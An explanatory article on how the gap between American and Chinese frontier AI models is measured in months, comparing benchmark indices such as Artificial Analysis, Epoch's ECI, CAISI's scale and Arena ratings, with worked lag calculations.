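# How far behind the AI frontier a country is: measuring the lag and reading it from market prices

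## What it means to be months behind

The AI gap between two countries is the difference in capability between the best AI models their developers have built. People usually express it as a length of time. If China is eight months behind the United States, the best Chinese model today performs about as well as the best American one did eight months ago. Nearly every published estimate concerns these two countries, because their companies build the strongest models. Research groups and government testers calculate their estimates from test scores, while ministers and chief executives often give a range without explaining how they got it.

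By the middle of 2026, American executives and policymakers had grown used to estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, gave that range in May, though only for the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had just measured the newest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek at about eight months behind. Some officials gave shorter estimates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said three to six months in April (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*), and the White House adviser David Sacks had given the same range in June 2025, according to PolitiFact.

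On July 16, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), and Axios declared the American lead gone. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quoted a post by Sacks: "This is concerning." *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come this close to the best American models for at least another six months.

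Outside coding, the claim soon looked weaker. A week after the launch, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. At the end of July the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, still estimated that China was six to eight months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated a lag of about five months from a composite index, a single score that combines results on many tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months.

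Estimates published within five months of each other ranged from zero to nine months. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about the evidence. But the estimates also cover different abilities, and some describe the present while others are guesses about the future.

### Three gaps on one timeline

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. CAISI counts only publicly released models, as is usual. Counting from release instead of first internal use can change a model's date by weeks. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the company launched it on April 7, and only to a small number of chosen organizations. scaling01 uses the April date, partly because nobody outside the labs knows when other models first ran internally. The follower is the country whose lag is being measured, or that country's best model.

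Suppose that country A leads, country B follows, and one index scores all their models. The numbers are invented.

| Date | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, year 1 | A's first model | 106 |
| October 1, year 1 | A's second model | 120 |
| November 1, year 1 | B's first model | 106 |
| August 1, year 2 | B's second model | 120 |

Now stand at December 1 of year 1.

- The **score gap** is the difference in points between the frontier and the follower's best model on the same date: 120 − 106 = 14 points.
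- The **backward lag** is how long ago the frontier first reached the level the follower has now. B is at 106, and A got there on April 1, so the backward lag is eight months.
- The **forward lag** is how long the follower takes to reach the level the frontier has now, counted from the date the frontier reached it. A got to 120 on October 1 and B gets there the following August, so the forward lag is ten months.

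Let *F*(*t*) and *G*(*t*) be the best scores of the frontier and the follower on date *t*, and let *T*<sub>F</sub>(*s*) and *T*<sub>G</sub>(*s*) be the dates they first reached score *s*. The score gap is *F*(*t*) − *G*(*t*). The backward lag is *t* − *T*<sub>F</sub>(*G*(*t*)), and the forward lag is *T*<sub>G</sub>(*F*(*t*)) − *T*<sub>F</sub>(*F*(*t*)).

On December 1 nobody can know the forward lag, because B's second model does not exist yet. The lag remains a forecast until that model arrives, which is why most published figures are backward lags. B's remaining wait on December 1 is eight months, but a forecaster who reports that wait as the lag leaves out the two months that had already passed.

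The backward lag also depends on the day it is measured. On November 1, when B's first model comes out, it is seven months. It then grows by a day every day, to almost sixteen months at the end of the following July, and drops to ten when B's second model comes out. These changes can occur even if neither country's engineers speed up or slow down, because the lag keeps growing between B's releases.

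CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore had a backward lag of about six months on the day of its release.

### Why people count in months

Some well-known statements give the gap as a percentage difference in scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 percent in October. Those figures don't by themselves show a near tie, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts, and on many indices the starting point is arbitrary. Two models at 150 and 145 are 3.3 percent apart. Subtracting 100 from every score would put them 10 percent apart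 without changing how the models compare or the lag in months.

Points on one index are not comparable to points on another. CAISI scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro 460 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite index from the research group Epoch AI, another Chinese model from that spring, Kimi K2.6, scored less than 7 points below GPT-5.5. CAISI defines its points so that 400 more multiply a model's odds of solving a given task by ten, but few readers will have a feel for what tenfold odds on a test question mean in practice.

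Results on the two scales can be compared by converting them to time. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so 7 points is roughly half a year of progress, compared with CAISI's eight months.

Measuring the lag in months is also useful for planning. The Financial Times opinion piece *China's own Mythos is coming* (April 2026) put Chinese models about seven months behind and concluded that the United States had seven months to secure its digital infrastructure before China could match Mythos. That conclusion treats a backward lag as a forward one. The two are equal if the follower retraces the frontier's path at a constant delay, but in the timeline above they differ by two months, which would matter to a security agency. For investors, the lag is roughly how long a developer can sell a product before a cheaper rival matches it. In July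 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that, as Axios observed, depend on frontier AI staying scarce.

How much capability a month's lag represents depends on how fast models are improving. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes half the time. scaling01 estimates that time horizons in software engineering double about every four months. On that trend, a follower eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader can. If progress speeds up, the same eight months will mean a larger difference in capability.

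tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object to asking for the number at all. They have in mind policymakers who are considering a deliberate slowdown of American labs and need to know what the gap would be under it. Some Chinese capability comes from American sources, such as smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). To the extent that it does, slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, and today's lag gives little idea by how much.

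### The developers

The American side of these comparisons rests mostly on three companies and the Chinese side on about six.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Stock exchange listing in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude, including Opus, Fable and Mythos | None |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | None |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Nasdaq, through its parent Alphabet |
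| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | None |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | None |
| Z.ai | China | GLM | Hong Kong |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | New York and Hong Kong |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | None |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | Hong Kong |

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. On January 8, 2026, it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, as CAISI notes, and MiniMax followed a day later. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are large consumer-internet companies for which AI models are one business among several, as they are for Google.

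The last column matters for estimating the gap from prices. Moonshot had no publicly traded shares when K3 came out, so investors reacted by trading shares of other companies. Those that fell included Z.ai and the American chipmaker Nvidia.

### Open-weight against closed is a different comparison

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so open models' lag behind closed ones tends to look like China's lag behind the United States. Epoch AI makes this point about its own US–China series, in which China trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 through 2025, ranging from four to fourteen.

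The lag of open models and the lag of China are similar enough that one is easily quoted as the other. The Decoder reports that UK AISI has put open models four to seven months behind, but that range is not an estimate for any country. Epoch AI finds that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open models are Chinese, so the difference between this figure and the seven-month average for China does not mean that open models are well ahead of Chinese ones. The four-month figure covers the first five months of 2026, and the seven-month figure covers three earlier years.

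There are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba offers some of its strongest models, including Qwen3-Max, only through an API. American open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma family and Nvidia's Nemotron family. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the best Chinese open models passed the best American ones in late 2024 and stayed ahead. In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-120b scored 139.64 on its release in August 2025, while an open Qwen3 model released eleven days earlier by Alibaba scored 145.26.

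Kimi K3 was briefly an exception. Moonshot launched it on July 16 but scheduled the release of its weights for July 27. Between those dates, it counted toward China's lag but not toward the lag of open-weight models. If Moonshot or Alibaba kept its best model closed for good, the two lags could differ permanently.

### Deciding which country a model belongs to

Measuring a country's lag requires assigning a nationality to every model. Lambert and Brand use the headquarters of the organization that released it, which they call "an imperfect proxy." For example, their list places AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States, and Hugging Face, which has French founders but its head office in New York, under Europe.

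The choice of which country to credit matters most for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American owner. In the data behind its US–China series, Epoch AI labels the lab's Gemini models with both the United States and the United Kingdom, but it describes every frontier model since 2023 as developed in the United States. In a later dataset, Epoch AI labels Gemini 3 Pro, one of those same models, with the United States only.

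The choice made almost no difference to China's lag at the end of 2025. The frontier model that no Chinese developer had yet passed was OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, which is American under any rule. For Britain, the choice determines the result. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 on the ECI in that first dataset, against 152.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Crediting Gemini to London would put Britain ahead of OpenAI, while crediting it to its owner's country would leave Britain with almost no models to measure.

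Models built on other models are even harder to assign to a country. The American coding company Cursor has said that it built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, as Gordon reports. Japan's Sakana AI claims that its Fugu Ultra reaches the level of Mythos by using American labs' models as interchangeable parts, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. If models are assigned by headquarters, Composer 2 is American and Fugu Ultra is Japanese, and Japan's lag is close to zero if Sakana's claim is right. That may be a fair answer for a customer comparing products, but it would mislead a Japanese official who wanted to know what the country could still run if the American labs cut off access.

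## How many test results become one score

Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Such a list can support very different claims about who is ahead, so measuring a lag in months usually starts by reducing each model's results to one number. Artificial Analysis averages the results, Epoch AI and CAISI fit formulas from educational testing, and Arena asks members of the public to choose between two answers.

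### Artificial Analysis: a weighted average

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests and publishes a weighted average between 0 and 100. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of this index, which has been in use since November 2026. The nine tests fall into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
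| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software to a standard its maintainers would accept | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work by typing commands | 10% |
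| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research workflows by typing commands | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or decline instead of guessing wrongly | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard academic questions | 10% |

Let *s*<sub>k</sub> be a model's result on test *k*, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and *w*<sub>k</sub> the test's weight. The index is 100 × Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>*s*<sub>k</sub>. A model that improves by ten percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 gains one index point, whether its result rises from 5 to 15 percent or from 85 to 95 percent.

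AA-Briefcase needs a conversion first, because its result is an Elo rating, a chess-style score calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating the firm has fixed at 1,000, therefore gets 0.25, worth 3.75 index points. Every further 100 rating points add 0.75 index points. The firm chose the 2,000, just as it chose the 15 percent weight. If it divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead on AA-Briefcase would count for twice as much.

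AI models do much of the judging. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash judge AA-Briefcase's head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis uses three judges instead of one to reduce bias toward models from a judge's own family. All three are American, so any remaining bias is unlikely to help a Chinese model.

These tests quickly become too easy for models. Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of the index between January and November 2026, and none of the ten tests in January's version 4.0 remains in its original form. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 launched, according to The Decoder. Such a drop distorts measurements of the gap if some models' scores fall more than others', as happened in the next revision.

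| Model | Version 4.0, April 2026 | Version 4.1, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), which put the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5. Seven weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1, in which GPT-5.5 led Kimi K2.6 by 12 points and the two Chinese models swapped ranks. The new version used harder agent tasks (jobs a model carries out over many steps, using tools), raised their category's weight from 25 to 34 percent, and dropped IFBench, a test that no longer separated the leading models.

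Each gap is correct for its own mix of tests, but a chart that took its April point from one version and its June point from the other would show China losing 6 points in seven weeks, even though only the index had changed. Scores are comparable over time only if they come from the same version. Artificial Analysis tries to limit the disruption. It wrote in September that it had deliberately held back updates during a run of major model launches (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

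### The Epoch Capabilities Index: estimating ability and difficulty together

Epoch AI's method for combining test results starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), with funding from Google DeepMind. Their 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks fill only about a fifth of the table, because nobody has run every model on every test. Averaging each model's results would be misleading, since a model that had taken only easy tests could come out on top.

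The method instead treats a benchmark score as the result of a meeting between a model and a test:

expected score = σ(*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>)

*C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's ability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20 to 80 percent, a model has to gain about 35 points of ability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A steep benchmark separates models close to its difficulty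 very well, but it gives little information about the rest, which all score near 0 or near 100.

Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that took different tests. Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 0.1 and that the easy one has a difficulty of 130. An old model scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its ability is also 130. A newer model scores 88 percent on the same test, which puts its ability 20 points higher, at 150. The newer model scores 27 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is about 160. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 50 percent. Its ability is therefore about 160, roughly 30 points above the old model's, although the two models have no test in common.

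In the real data, the slopes are unknown and the results partly contradict each other. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for values that come close to reproducing the whole table. The calculation doesn't use release dates, countries or computing power. This helps in measuring a lag, because any steady rise in the frontier comes from the test results rather than an assumption about time.

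The links are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most results lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this made them overestimate how hard those benchmarks are.

#### Anchors and error bands

The test results alone can't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving the slopes, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150, so 20 ECI points is the distance between those two models. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a score is informative only in comparison with other scores.

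Every model except the two anchors gets a 90 percent error band, which describes its position relative to them. In data that Epoch AI downloaded on September 1, 2026, Kimi K3 scored 157.3, with a band from 154.7 to 159.7, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a band from 159.3 to 165.8. The 5.2-point gap between them is approximate, and an error of three points in either direction would equal more than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The bands overlap slightly, but this doesn't show that the models are equal, because one calculation produces all the scores and their errors may go in the same direction. The uncertainty is much larger for models farther from the anchors. The band for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, runs from 86 to 103.

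Scores can also change after publication, even for models that nobody has tested again, because Epoch AI recalculates all scores as new results come in. In the data behind Epoch AI's US–China series, Gemini 3 Pro was almost 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2. In the September data, GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point. If Gemini is treated as London-based, that change would remove Britain's lead over OpenAI. GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from under 7 points in one dataset to 7.7 in the later one.

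A new model's score is especially likely to change, because it is based on few tests at first. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 within days of its launch, nearly 2 points below the September figure. Epoch AI requires at least four results between 10 and 90 percent before it scores a model.

Epoch AI also takes some of its results from developers' own reports, and developers can choose which results to publish. It adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model did well. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by running all its tests itself.

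### CAISI: one task at a time

CAISI uses a simpler formula from the same family. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(*θ*<sub>i</sub> − *δ*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability and *δ*<sub>j</sub> is the task's difficulty. Unlike the ECI, CAISI's formula has no slope, and it uses results on individual tasks instead of a benchmark's overall score. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain gets equal weight, and so does each benchmark within a domain, so adding another mathematics contest doesn't make mathematics count for more. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

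It then converts the abilities to an Elo-style scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. CAISI says that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). This appears to be rounded from the usual Elo convention, in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Under that convention, the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14, times V4 Pro's. Exact tripling would give 12.5 times. CAISI puts a 95 percent margin of 28 points on each score. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points, which corresponds to between 11 and 18 times the odds.

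What that does to a model's chances depends on the task:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The estimate that GPT-5.5 has 14 times V4 Pro's odds of success applies to a single task. A benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones, which makes the gap in odds between overall scores smaller. If V4 Pro had a 90 percent chance at half of a benchmark's tasks and a 10 percent chance at the other half, it would score 50 percent. GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on every task, would score 80 percent, which is only four times the odds overall. The estimate can therefore be consistent with the smaller gap in CAISI's benchmark results. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in other programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent, a difference of 4.5 times in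 odds.

A gap in ECI points, by contrast, implies different odds on different benchmarks. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 9.4 points in Epoch AI's September data. Under Epoch's formula, that lead implies about seven times the odds on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and about twice the odds on one as shallow as WeirdML.

CAISI says it left out the slope for simplicity and strong predictive performance. Without a slope, if two models attempt the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted total always gets the higher ability. In that respect, CAISI's scale is close to a weighted average. The formula also affects the size of the gaps between models, and it can be used when some results are missing. For example, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in its main cyber benchmark and used the formula to estimate that it would score 32 percent on the full set.

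### Arena: votes instead of answer keys

Arena has no answer key. A user types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, on which the chance that model A beats model B is

*P*(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

This is CAISI's curve again, with the rival's rating in place of the task's difficulty.

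The 2.7 percent gap in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes from these ratings. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent of 1,464. Under the formula, a 39-point lead gives Claude a 56 percent chance of winning a vote between the two. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating would leave that chance unchanged but raise the percentage gap from 2.7 to 8.4.

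Stanford HAI gives percentages for other pairs as well, which shows how little the figure conveys:

| Leader and follower | Points | Percent | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and DeepSeek-R1, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7 | 56% |
| GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2 | 73% |

A version of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, scores 94 on the ECI, and GPT-4 scores 126. That difference is bigger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which a reader who saw only "15.2 percent" would hardly guess. For the same reason, 2.7 percent is weak support for Stanford HAI's conclusion that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed."

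The win rate is a better summary, but it measures which replies people prefer for the prompts they happen to send. If both models can answer a prompt well, the vote comes down to taste, so a model that wins 56 percent of votes could still be much better at hard tasks. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead on CAISI's scale means it has 14 times the odds of solving a task, while the same lead on Arena would mean it wins 93 percent of votes.

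Developers can also tune models to Arena. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that letting developers test variants privately could distort the rankings. They also found that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. A high rating can therefore partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

Even so, Arena's points have a concrete meaning, because anyone can convert them into a chance of winning. The online essay *General capability* credits Elo-type ratings with this and criticizes the ECI for lacking it. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because the designers built the scale that way. This matters less for a lag than for claims about how much better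 one model is than another. A backward lag depends only on when the frontier passed the follower's level, and stretching part of the scale would not change that date.

### Weights, ceilings and uneven skills

scaling01's main objection to the Artificial Analysis index is that people choose its weights by hand. In version 4.1, agent tasks and coding made up 58 percent of the total. scaling01 concludes that the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability, while granting that its rankings fit users' experience well.

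The ECI reduces the role of hand-set weights, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. The ECI formula also requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings. The estimated ability reflects whatever the chosen benchmarks have in common, so adding ten coding tests would shift it toward coding. CAISI's equal weights are as much a choice as Artificial Analysis' percentages, though critics can see both sets of weights and recalculate the scores with different ones. Arena's users set the weights through the prompts they send.

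Another problem is that scores bunch together near the top of a test. In a plain average, going from 90 to 95 percent counts the same as going from 50 to 55. On the logistic curve, going from 90 to 95 takes as much extra ability as going from 50 to 68. scaling01 ran into this when comparing the Artificial Analysis index with the ECI across many models, because a straight line fitted badly. Applying the inverse of the logistic curve, which stretches out both ends of the scale, to the index scores cut the average error by 37 percent.

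Artificial Analysis deals with compression by replacing tests. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had nearly mastered. For version 5.0 it removed 30 of CritPt's 70 physics problems because seven frontier models had solved them on every attempt. Replacing tests keeps the leading models' scores apart, but it also causes the breaks between versions.

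Epoch AI and CAISI can keep old tests because the logistic curve stretches small differences between scores near 100 percent. But it also magnifies the effect of errors in the tests. On the curve, 99 and 99.9 percent are about as far apart as 90 and 99, so one badly worded question can shift a strong model's estimate. Epoch AI limits this effect by treating any score above 99.9 percent as 99.9. Its rule about results between 10 and 90 percent also ensures that no model's score rests entirely on tests that are far too easy or too hard for it.

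The objection that a single number hides uneven skills applies to all four scales. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo open models at the research institute Ai2, argued against averaging in February 2026, in response to a chart of the Artificial Analysis index that showed open models close behind closed ones (Lambert 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*). Lambert argued that an average hides the flaws of the tests that go into it. For example, almost three quarters of the coding benchmark SWE-bench comes from one software project, Django. An average can also hide a very poor result on a single test. Lambert added that developers can overfit to public benchmarks fairly easily, while the leading American labs have a better idea of which abilities matter. For the Olmo models, Lambert's rule is "no averaging across our evaluation suite."

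Lambert bet that the index had become a little unrepresentative of the frontier, not that open models were closer than ever. The scores Artificial Analysis published in April fit that view. The three best open models were 6 to 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on the overall index. On CritPt they scored between 4 and 12 percent, compared with 27 for GPT-5.5, and on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, they were at least 15 points behind. Two months later, version 4.1 of the index doubled Kimi K2.6's deficit. Lambert said he had no better index to offer. A table of separate results shows differences that an average hides, but it doesn't give a single lag.

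Artificial Analysis has since made overfitting harder by using more held-out tests, whose questions or answers are not public. These tests made up 40 percent of the index in September, twice their share in version 4.1, and more than half in version 5. This helps with Lambert's complaint about public benchmarks, but a good result on one private test can still offset a bad result on another.

Combining test results into a single number loses some information. Ho and colleagues used each model's estimated ability to predict its individual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for about 81 percent of the variation, so models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models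 showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

CAISI and Artificial Analysis publish results for each benchmark next to the combined score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores, each calculated from the benchmarks in a single field. These scales too set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so a model that scores 155 in mathematics and 150 in coding is ahead of GPT-5 in mathematics and level with it in coding, but is not necessarily better at mathematics than at coding. Models can still be compared within one field, so an analyst can work out a country's lag separately for mathematics and coding, and the two lags may be based on different models.

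## How a difference in scores becomes a number of months

The quickest way to convert a score gap into a lag is to divide it by the rate at which the frontier score rises. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Kimi K3 scores 5.2 ECI points below Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of just under 4.5 months.

That calculation assumes steady progress, but the frontier stays flat for weeks and then jumps when a company releases a better model. Most analysts therefore look up when an earlier frontier model reached the follower's score.

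### Finding the nearest frontier models

The analyst starts with a list of models that set a new record on the index when they came out, then finds where the follower's score falls in that list. The follower almost never matches a frontier model exactly, so it usually lands between two of them. This is K3's place in the September data:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Months before K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
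| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 155.07 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 156.22 | 5.3 |
| **Kimi K3** | July 16, 2026 | 157.33 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 158.55 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.71 | 2.8 |

GPT-5.3 Codex came out 161 days before K3, and GPT-5.4 Pro came out 133 days before it, which puts K3's lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months. scaling01 got the same range in July from K3's preliminary score of 155.5, because K3 also fell between those two models in that version of the data.

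If the backward lag is measured from the release of the first model to reach K3's level, GPT-5.4 Pro, it is 4.4 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule to the Artificial Analysis index. For each record-setting open model, yaroslavvb finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 in June 2026, so its lag was 3.4 months. All the scores, including those of models from 2023, come from version 4.1 of the index, so version changes don't affect the series.

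The longer end of the bracket is also useful because OpenAI may have had an unreleased model as good as K3 at some point between February and March. If so, 4.4 months is too short for the lag measured from when the capability first existed.

The bracket can be much wider when frontier releases are far apart. DeepSeek-R1 came out on January 20, 2025, and its score of 139.7 in the September data falls between those of OpenAI's o1-mini, released on September 12, 2024, and o1, released on December 17. R1 was therefore between 1.1 months behind (counting from o1) and 4.3 months behind (counting from o1-mini).

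An analyst can also measure the lag on individual benchmarks, without a composite index. *How far behind are open models?* does this for 17 benchmarks, measuring the time between when a closed model first crosses a score threshold, such as 40 or 45 percent, and when an open model first crosses the same threshold. R1 crossed several thresholds that o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier, so each one counts as a gap of 4.3 months.

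The method requires a judgment about missing results, because an untested model might have crossed a threshold earlier. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, and the human analysts overruled it in several cases. The method is also biased toward lucky results, because the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than others to have scored above its true ability. A group with more tested models has more chances of such a result. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open ones, so this bias tends to date the closed models' crossing too early and make the gap look longer. Any frontier built from record scores has the same problem.

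### Interpolation and trend lines

To get a single number from the bracket, an analyst can assume that the frontier rose at a constant rate between the two releases. If the model below has score *s*<sub>L</sub> and date *t*<sub>L</sub>, and the model above has score *s*<sub>U</sub> and date *t*<sub>U</sub>, the frontier reached the follower's score *s* on

*t*<sub>L</sub> + (*t*<sub>U</sub> − *t*<sub>L</sub>) × (*s* − *s*<sub>L</sub>) / (*s*<sub>U</sub> − *s*<sub>L</sub>)

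In the September data, K3 scores 1.11 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, and GPT-5.4 Pro scores 2.33 points above GPT-5.3 Codex. K3 is therefore 48 percent of the way from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.3 Codex was released on February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro 28 days later, so the estimated date is 13 days after February 5, or February 18. That gives a lag of 4.9 months.

scaling01's interpolated figure was 5.3 months, almost the same as the long end of the bracket, because the preliminary score put K3 barely above GPT-5.3 Codex. A slightly lower score would have put K3 below GPT-5.3 Codex and changed the bracket to between 5.3 and 7.1 months. The interpolated lag would hardly have moved. This stability is the main advantage of interpolation, though nobody outside the labs can check whether capability really rose smoothly between releases.

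A trend-line estimate replaces the individual releases with a straight line for each country. The lag is then the vertical distance between the lines, divided by the slope of the frontier's line:

lag = (frontier line − follower line) / frontier slope

If both lines have the same slope, the lag is constant. If the follower's line is less steep, the lag grows over time, even if some of the follower's releases temporarily narrow the gap.

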